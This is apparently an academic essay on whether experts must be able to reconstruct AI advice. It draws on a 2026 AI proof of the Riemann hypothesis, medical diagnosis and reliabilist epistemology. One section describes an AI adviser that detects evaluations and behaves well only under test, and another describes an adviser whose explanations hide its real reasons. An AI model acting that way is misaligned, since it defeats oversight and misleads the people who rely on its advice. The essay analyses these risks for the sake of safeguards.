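A recent example comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part ½. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this means the primes stay close to their expected pattern. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is off by not much more than $\sqrt{x}$. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by not much more than a million.

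Experts did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. When Claude's result came out in August, the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any known approach to the hypothesis itself. In October the mathematician Terence Tao said on a podcast that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, and adds that the proof came five weeks later.

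On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he had found a proof with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He held back the written versions, which ran to more than 250,000 pages according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

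Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for months, and at first he set the direction. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge also credits Claude with the key idea, which the Chinese news site ifeng Technology (2026) summarizes. Calculus offers tools for smooth curves that have no good counterpart for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the effect of these tools by chaining many special transformations, about $\sqrt{X}$ of them for a sequence of length $X$. Alpöge thinks this idea would have startled mathematicians even without the rest of the proof.

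Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof as important as one of the Riemann Hypothesis, but this one took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared full confidence in the result and left it to other mathematicians to explain the new ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

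The three readings of the reproducibility requirement lead to different conclusions here. The proof fails if experts must be able to produce it unaided, since number theorists had tried for 167 years. It passes if they only have to check it. If they must be able to reconstruct it with guidance, it failed on the day of the announcement even for Alpöge, who knew the proof better than any other person. The theorem was still useful. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and they could drop the assumption without understanding why it is true. This is an argument for relying on results that experts have checked but can't yet reconstruct.

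### Efforts to understand the proof

Other mathematicians began reconstructing the proof at once, mostly with AI. McBurnett, a programmer who follows machine-checked mathematics, lists what they had produced by the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, making it about 58 times shorter. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, and followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a readable 73-page account, with the steps still taken on trust clearly identified. Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that a talk by Thorne, a number theorist, drew hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December.

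The overall route is already fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki, who built the illustrated atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps:

1. The hard estimate concerns certain sums over the primes. It shows that in some stretches of the number line, arbitrarily far out, these sums never rise much above $\sqrt{x}$. Each stretch runs from a number $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for instance from 10,000 to a million.
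2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would leave a trace in those sums that contradicts the estimate. There are therefore no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero to the right of the line with one to the left. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left, and all of them lie on the line.

A specialist can work through steps 2 and 3 in the usual way. Mathematicians still understand step 1 less well, because it contains Claude's long chains of transformations and tools from several distant parts of number theory. As of early December 2026, they have reconstructed the outline and some of the parts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

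A finding that fails guided reconstruction can therefore pass later, if someone explains it better. A regulator could treat the failure as provisional and tell the developer to resubmit with a clearer explanation. The delay does little harm in pure mathematics, but in medicine patients may die while they wait, and a reconstruction that takes years is effectively a ban for people who are ill now.

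### Why a correct answer might not be enough

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be shareable and intelligible, and should give people insight. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true, and could then pass them on. They also argue that a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on testimony, since a reader who doubts it can in principle check the proof alone.

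That is very close to the condition that the expert may not use "the system found this" as a step in their reasoning. But it is an ideal, as De Toffoli and Duede partly concede. Published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and mathematicians routinely trust colleagues for tools from outside their specialty.

The Riemann proof makes this trust hard to avoid. Zador, with Claude's help, sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the other proofs, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. He warns that the numbers are rough, because he is not a mathematician and software did the sorting. But if they are even roughly right, very few people could rebuild the whole proof alone. A group might manage it with each member vouching for one part, much as a surgeon,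 a radiologist and an oncologist each answer for part of a cancer patient's treatment plan. Anyone writing a rule based on guided reconstruction would have to decide whether that counts.

Tao (2026) reaches a similar position in *Mathematics in the age of AI* by asking what mathematicians are trying to achieve. He argues that solving as many open problems as possible is not enough, because somebody also has to verify the solutions, explain them clearly and get other mathematicians to absorb them. Finally, the results have to enter the textbooks, each with "its right proof rather than its first proof". These goals used to go together, because people who solved a hard problem usually learned something they could teach. AI can now produce solutions much faster than mathematicians can digest them, so Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing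 and rewriting.

Tao also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it that is correct and credits the right people. He would treat a proof as incomplete if nobody can explain it well, including one that a computer has verified. He published this three months before the Riemann proof, which plainly failed the test when it appeared. The talk is a good practical test of guided reconstruction because a speaker can't answer specialists' questions for long by citing the software's authority.

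Not all of this carries over to professional advice. Understanding is one of the goals of mathematics, but patients go to a doctor to get better, and most would take a drug that works over one the doctor can explain. The practical benefits of understanding do carry over. Tao points out that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory, and that AI systems learned mathematics from theories people had digested. Similarly, a doctor who understands a new treatment can adapt it to an unusual patient and teach it to others.

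### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

A reader can follow every step of an explanation, reason correctly, and still come away with a false belief if the explanation leaves out evidence. Suppose a program recommends a drug and cites three studies in its favor. The doctor reads all three, finds them sound and agrees, but the program left out two larger studies that found no benefit.

Good writing can make this worse. Tao observes that when people write up a proof, they leave signs of which parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. AI-written proofs often make routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

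Even a slow, expert reading can miss errors. Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for about twelve years on his own proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published the 940-page draft. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so proving that step would already prove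 the hypothesis.

The draft was unfinished, however. Cailianshe's report on *The Music of the Primes* (2026) quotes Masullo as saying that the draft was not fit to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors. He had planned to spend about a year improving it, and Conrad says it is now under major revision. The case is still worrying for guided reconstruction. A leading expert had months to study the argument, with its author available to answer questions, and apparently did not see that the central step was missing, while a doctor may have only ten minutes to check AI advice.

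Where a check exists, experts can combine it with reconstruction, but this works only if both apply to the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, studied what happens when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. The AI succeeds if Lean accepts the translation, so it may change the argument without saying so until Lean does. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. Even if the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, someone who studies the written proof learns an argument that no computer has checked. Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, but the new expositions could bring it back, since AI systems drafted them to explain the code. Naskręcki's atlas deals with this by linking each step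 to the Lean source.

Another reply is to have the reader do more than read. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes how the mathematician Martin Hairer tries to break AI-generated arguments, traces their ideas to the original sources and rewrites them in his own words. A doctor who traced the sources would probably find the two missing studies. This work takes much longer than reading a summary, and a developer who promises that doctors can rebuild the advice should count that time.

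### After the expert has seen the answer

A second opinion is valuable because two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake, unless they share a misconception. An expert who has seen the AI's answer cannot give a fully independent opinion, because they know the AI's conclusion and may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the software is right nine times out of ten, and a doctor who works through a correct recommendation accepts it 95% of the time. If the doctor accepts only 5% of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted recommendation is right is

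$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 99.4\%.$$

But if seeing the answer leads the doctor to accept 60% of the wrong ones, the figure drops to 93.4%, which is not much better than the software's own 90%. The doctor may feel equally sure in both cases, but the value of their agreement depends on how often they would have rejected bad advice.

Hospitals can recover some independence by changing the order of events. A doctor could write down a plan before seeing the recommendation, so that any change of mind is visible. For a new idea this helps only a little, because the doctor's first plan will nearly always differ from it. A better method may be to give the evidence and hold back the conclusion. In the example of the enzyme, a second doctor would receive the patient's record and the two papers, and say what they would prescribe. The quantity of interest is then

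$$P(\text{expert recommends } r \mid \text{case, basis}),$$

where the basis is the evidence the software relied on. This is like unaided reproduction with the two papers added to the doctor's information. It allows discoveries, because the software may still point to papers that nobody had connected, and a persuasive argument for the drug can't influence the result. It doesn't remove the software's influence over which papers the doctor reads, and it fails if the papers give the answer away.

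Independence matters less when the steps are easy to judge one at a time. A careful reader who already knows that a theorem is true can still check whether each step of its proof is valid. Medical judgments more often depend on how much weight to give a small trial or an uncertain side effect, and knowing the answer can influence that weighting.

### Good reasons that were not the model's reasons

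Even a correct reconstruction may not show why the model gave the advice. For example, a model might learn from hospital records in which richer patients received drug A and also lived longer for other reasons. It might then recommend drug A to a new patient because she resembles those patients, but write an explanation based on a clinical guideline that does support drug A for her. The doctor would read the guideline and agree.

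Defenders of guided reconstruction can say that nothing has gone wrong. The patient gets the right drug, and the doctor has a good reason for prescribing it. People have long distinguished how someone finds an idea from what justifies it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited some of his formulas to a goddess, and other mathematicians accepted them once someone had proved them.

This is convincing for one patient, but less so for the next thousand. The model will keep favoring drug A for patients who resemble the rich ones, even where the guideline is less clear, and it may find a respectable citation each time. A doctor who judges each explanation on its merits would not see the pattern. The same gap would help a system with aims of its own. The strict rule would leave such a system only a few recommendations to choose from, but guided reconstruction allows any recommendation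 it can make a good enough case for. Testing whether a model's explanation matches what influenced its answer could narrow the gap, but guided reconstruction doesn't require such tests. Auditors who compare recommendations across many patients might also notice that drug A goes mostly to the rich.

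## The case for relying on tested results without rebuilding them

If a good explanation can hide the real reason for a recommendation, it may be better to judge the system by how often it is right. On this view, a doctor is justified in following advice when there is good evidence that its source is reliable, even if nobody can work through the reasoning. The FDA's device route already allows this for software that doctors can't review.

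Requiring that experts be able to reconstruct AI advice can mean using a less accurate program. Suppose a program whose reasoning doctors can't follow picks the right antibiotic for 95% of patients, and the best program they can follow picks it for 90%. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients would give 500 more of them the wrong drug if it used the second program. Defenders of the requirement have to argue that understanding the advice justifies those extra errors.

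### How much experts already take on trust

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it is often rational to believe things without having the evidence for them. Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence for a claim and a patient has none. The patient can still have good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons for the claim, such as knowing that the researcher did the necessary work. Hardwig thinks this makes the patient's belief rational even if the patient could never learn to do the research, can't judge its quality and may not understand it. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, because nobody can gather the evidence for more than a tiny part of what is known.

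B's reasons are about A, and they add nothing to the case for the claim. B can ask another expert whether A is competent, but this only lengthens the chain of experts, which according to Hardwig has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had put similar effort into the equipment. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group knows the result.

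Patients are in B's position whenever they see a doctor. Haupt points out in *Artificial Professional Advice* that the advice is valuable because the patient lacks the doctor's knowledge, and that a license signals in advance that the advice is reliable.

The argument applies less clearly to AI. Each part of the physics experiment had somebody who could defend it, but there may be nobody who can defend a neural network's reasoning. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI is a problem for the usual picture of science as a network of trust between people. One answer is to rely ultimately on the people who tested the system. They know how often such recommendations were right, though they don't know why the system recommends a drug for a particular patient.

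### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue for relying on tested results. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors can rarely explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century without being certain why it does.

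London adds that treatments with convincing explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, then stopped the trial early because those people were getting more cancer and dying more often. Flecainide also harmed patients despite a convincing explanation. A doctor could have reconstructed the reasoning behind all three treatments and agreed with it.

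These cases show that an explanation is a poor substitute for a trial, but explanations could still be useful after a trial, and a regulator could ask for both. London answers that asking for both can mean settling for a less accurate program, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He also doubts that doctors meet the standard themselves. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several diseases often relies on associations learned from experience, which colleagues can't inspect. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly calls humans "fundamentally opaque", and adds that explanations solve nothing unless people trust the explanations too.

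London would let a program do only the specific task it has been tested on. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the rating to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London thinks they should instead have been clear about which question the network had been trained to answer. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that predicting who will die under usual care is different from deciding who can safely go home, and looking inside a model is one way to notice.

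### What makes a computation reliable

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a machine that reliably makes good espresso, so its next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to check. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computation.

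Goldman's version doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to be able to give reasons, and they list four grounds:

1. *Verification and validation.* Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though one had 5–10% more people infected.
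3. *A history of successes and failures* with the methods used.
4. *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each ground needs its own support, since a validation method could itself be unreliable. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a good score is not enough to make a system reliable. His main example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It sorted about 95% of the photographs correctly. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the first result was not just memorization. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws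 and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these to the distance between someone's eyes. He would therefore judge software by its technical performance, whether it builds on established science, and whether other scientists have scrutinized its results.

This makes the theory more plausible but makes it harder for new discoveries to qualify, because established science offers less support for them. Durán addresses this by accepting a result that comes from data analysis alone once scientists have fitted it into what they know and clinical trials have supported it.

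### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the extreme case, because it checks every step of a proof that the user may not understand at all. It accepts a line only if the line follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, and the part that enforces the rules is small enough for specialists to study. Hardwig's chain then ends with people who understand the checker, and nobody has to understand the theorem, as the Riemann proof showed. Because the checker tests the proof in question, the user doesn't have to generalize from other proofs, as they would with a track record.

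In Durán and Formanek's terms, though, a checker verifies but does not validate. Suppose a hospital wants a proof that its software never lets a patient exceed the daily limit of a drug. An engineer defines the remaining allowance as the limit minus the amount given, and the checker accepts a proof that this allowance is never below zero. But Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no negatives, so 3 minus 5 is 0, and the theorem holds even for a patient who has received twice the limit.

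Experts can rely on a proof checker instead of reconstructing a proof if they can read the statement being proved and agree that it means what they want. They can do this for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines to state, but nobody knows how to state "this is the best treatment for this patient" precisely enough for a proof checker.

### What a track record covers

Suppose a program has given good advice $n$ times in a row. If its true error rate is $q$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-q)^n$. This falls to 5% when

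$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 cases without an error, an error rate of 1% is still just about credible. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases, and this assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the previous ones.

That assumption often fails. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) describes a vision model that recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When researchers rotated the vehicles, it got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Reliability can also change over time. Programs that predicted demand for products worked well until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel. Buijsman sensibly proposes measuring reliability only over inputs similar to the one at hand, but then somebody has to judge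 which inputs are similar, and that can be hard for an opaque system. Durán notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses another objection, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that a single terrible error may be reason enough to stop trusting a system, even if it barely changes the success rate. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space provided. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the grounds for reliability is missing or faulty, and in this case nobody had properly checked that the old software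 suited the new rocket. That is a fair diagnosis of Ariane 5, but a missing check is much easier to identify after a failure than before it.

A track record can replace reconstruction when someone has recorded how past cases turned out, there are enough of those cases given how much harm a mistake could do, and there is good reason to think the new case is like them.

### Decisions that are rare, slow or contested

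A randomized trial can support a treatment that nobody had used before, if researchers can measure its outcomes in time. In early 2020, scientists used a search system from the company BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Patients recover or die within weeks, so a large trial could produce results before the end of the year.

Testing whether a drug prevents dementia in healthy fifty-year-olds might take twenty years. Researchers can get results sooner by measuring something else, like protein deposits in the brain, but then they are trusting a theory that connects the deposits to the disease. Cardiologists trusted this kind of theory when they prescribed flecainide.

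Other advice concerns rare events, such as how a city should respond to the first cases of an unknown infection. There is no record of similar decisions to test the advice against, and there are too few cases for a trial. Astronomers face a comparable problem with black holes, which they can't observe up close. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses the term "link uncertainty" for the difficulty of showing that an opaque model corresponds to the world.

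Contested decisions are harder because people disagree about what would count as success. A trial can establish that a cancer drug adds two months of life and causes severe nausea, but not whether the two months are worth it. Hardwig concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson has no rational way to choose between them and should suspend belief if possible, which it isn't for a patient who needs treatment this week.

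Reliabilists can reasonably reply that reconstruction doesn't work well for these decisions either. If there are no outcomes to learn from, an expert who follows the reasoning can only say that it sounds plausible, and the reasoning for radical mastectomy sounded plausible too. The expert may still spot a false premise or a missing option, so reconstruction has some value. Durán and Formanek seem to accept something like this when they say that in climate science, where validation data are scarce, the justification for a simulation comes largely from expert knowledge.

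### When the adviser behaves differently under test

Even a long record on the right kind of case can mislead if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

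An AI adviser could do the same if it could distinguish tests from real use and had a reason to treat them differently. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the adviser is reliable everywhere, and $D$ the hypothesis that it is reliable only under test. Both predict that it will pass every test, so

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{all tests passed})}{P(H \mid \text{all tests passed})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}.$$

A thousand more passes leave the ratio unchanged. They only make it less likely that the adviser is incompetent.

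Hardwig allows people to reject an expert's word if the expert is lying or has a stake in the answer. He thinks bad faith matters less among experts, because their peers can test their arguments and will detect it. That protection weakens when an AI system gives advice that no human expert can assess.

Reliabilists can respond that testing should continue after release. A hospital could secretly check real recommendations against patients' outcomes, as drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a drug. If the adviser can't tell which cases will be checked, it has to behave well in all of them to keep a clean record. This is probably the best available answer for common decisions with quick results. It doesn't help against a system that behaves well until some rare and important decision, since the first failure might be the only one that matters. Reconstruction doesn't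 guarantee protection against this either, since the adviser writes the explanation.

### What recent critics would add

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it should instead assess whether the belief a person forms after seeing the output is reliable, which depends on the person. They discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory believing it is safe, while an engineer who reads the same map would be more careful.

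Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. An error rate of one in a thousand might be fine for a program that recommends skin creams, but not for one that tells police where they can safely walk. Most users can't tell whether a system meets the standard, so they want independent certifiers to check. The certifiers would need to know the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what the developers have done about them. This is much less work than reconstructing each recommendation, but it does require looking inside the system. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise argues that no one can judge whether a computational tool is reliable without considering its internal features.

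Explanations of individual outputs may help certifiers less than they hope. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) finds that existing explanations of neural networks sometimes fail robustness tests, and that this makes the networks less trustworthy. It leaves open how strongly robust explanations correlate with correct results, which a certifier would most want to know.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. A doctor's oversight is supposed to make such tools acceptable, but it can do so only if the doctor can tell when to overrule the program. Haupt warns that a licensed physician who knows nothing about the technology may not be qualified to supervise it.

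## How much good advice the strict rule would exclude

Explanations can mislead and a track record may not cover the case at hand, so the strict rule may be the best choice if it excludes little good advice. One way to estimate the loss is to take cases where an AI system was right and ask which would pass unaided reproduction, guided reconstruction or checking.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than strong players thought sensible at that stage, and it went on to win the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move an exceptionally strong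 and novel idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

AlphaGo estimated how likely a human was to play each move, and used the estimates to decide which moves to examine. David Silver, who led the project, told Wired that the estimate for Move 37 was one in ten thousand. In the strict rule's notation, $h(r) = 0.0001$, which is a thousand times too low for a threshold of $p = 0.1$. A regulator could allow the move by lowering $p$ to 0.0001, but the ceiling on expected harm, which is $1/p$ times the experts' harm, would then rise from 10 times to 10,000 times.

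AlphaGo's estimate isn't quite the probability that the rule needs, because DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to predict human moves mainly from the online games of strong amateurs, and Lee was much better than they were. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move, Move 78, to which AlphaGo had also given a probability of about one in ten thousand. A rule based on these estimates would have forbidden a move that a human found during the game.

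The cost of excluding a good move is less than the move is worth, because the adviser can recommend something else. If $V(r)$ is the value of recommendation $r$ and $r^*$ is the best one the system can find, the loss in a single case is

$$V(r^*) - \max_{r:\,h(r)\geq p} V(r).$$

Suppose Move 37 gave AlphaGo a 60% chance of winning and the best conventional move would have given it 58%. The rule would have lowered its chance of winning by two percentage points. The loss would be far greater in medicine if the only drug that works for a patient is one that hardly any doctor would think of.

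### Diagnoses that most doctors miss

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) explains that both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

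It is tempting to conclude that the strict rule would throw away the difference, which is 47 correct diagnoses in every 100 hard cases. But the averages don't support this. Consider two ways in which physicians could score 36% on 100 cases:

- Each case is one that 36% of physicians solve. Every correct diagnosis then passes a threshold of 0.1, MAI-DxO may give all 83 of them, and the rule costs nothing.
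- All physicians solve the same 36 cases, and nobody solves the other 64. At least 47 of MAI-DxO's correct diagnoses then fail, and the ones that pass are useless because every physician would have made them anyway.

Under the first possibility, an adviser can do a lot of good while following the strict rule, because it can help every doctor who misses something that a third of their colleagues would have seen. The real cases presumably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where would require results for each case.

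A low score also doesn't mean that no physician could make the diagnosis. The New England Journal publishes these cases because doctors eventually worked out what was wrong, often with help from specialists and after many tests. Whether the strict rule excludes a diagnosis can therefore depend on whether the intended expert is a generalist working alone or a team like the one that solved the case.

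A rule that allows the expert a textbook will probably exclude fewer diagnoses than one that doesn't. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes an earlier study in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the same journal. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British generalists averaged 19.9% on that study's cases without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The doctors in the 2026 study, who had reference materials, did almost twice as well. The studies may differ in other ways, so the books don't necessarily account for the whole gap.

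A regulator would also have to decide which test results the expert gets. If MAI-DxO orders a blood test that fewer than one in ten doctors would have ordered, and the result points clearly to a rare disease, most doctors who see the result might make the same diagnosis. The strict rule could therefore permit the diagnosis but block the test that led to it.

Finally, the rule would block some of MAI-DxO's mistakes. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 of every 100 hard cases, and some of its wrong diagnoses were probably ones few doctors would have made. The rule's net harm is the benefit of the good advice it excludes minus the harm of the bad advice it excludes, and hit rates don't measure either one.

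### Calculations that an expert could do in a day

Physics provides a clearer case, because the researchers chose problems they knew experts could solve. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning someone who knows the right technique can apply it to a new case. Each has an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess, such as a long decimal number.

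The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could use the internet and write and run its own programs. It got 49 of the 50 right, at a total cost of $116, or about $2.33 per problem. The runner-up, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got 46.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. In one problem, the solver has to find the four-dimensional counterpart of a published five-dimensional result by adapting the equations and writing a program that solves them without breaking down at the endpoints. One of the physicists who published the original calculation needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues think that only a few other experts could have done it before modern AI, and that those experts would have needed several days.

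If the rule allows a world expert a day to reproduce an answer, most of Astra's answers should pass. Astra adds speed and low cost, and the strict rule preserves both because it restricts what the adviser may recommend, not how fast. A physicist could still get 49 correct answers for the price of a dinner instead of spending weeks on them.

How much good advice the rule excludes depends on how much time it gives the expert. If it allows only the hour that the user can spare, nearly all 49 answers fail. Allowing a full day seems reasonable, since the ceiling on harm is then based on experts who took their time. But a user with one hour can't redo the calculation, so they may find it harder to defend the result as their own.

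The estimate of a day also has some weaknesses. Chandra and colleagues did not time experts working without AI, and some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems. Astra's initial score was also too low. When the researchers asked the contributors about several answers they had marked wrong, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra turned out to be right. A developer who tested the rule by asking only one of these experts would have blocked Astra's correct answer, though it could still pass at $p = 0.1$, since other experts might have avoided the error.

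The problems also cover only part of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must choose a theory and ask a good question about it before they have a concrete calculation to do, and in their experience AI agents are still poor at picking interesting problems. Astra's score is therefore weak evidence of how much good advice the rule would exclude when a physicist asks what to study.

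### Two results in mathematics

Two conjectures that fell to AI in 2026 show how differently finding, checking and rebuilding can turn out.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be undone near a given point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output.

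On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as a very casual post on X. With $u = 1 + xy$, the map sends $(x, y, z)$ to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}
&u^3 z + y^2 u\,(4 + 3xy),\\
&y + 3x u^2 z + 3x y^2 (4 + 3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z.
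\end{aligned}$$

Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check the counterexample. The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet the map sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the output doesn't determine the input. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement, and they wrote one themselves.

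Finding the map was far harder, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that anyone would have found the map by brute force.

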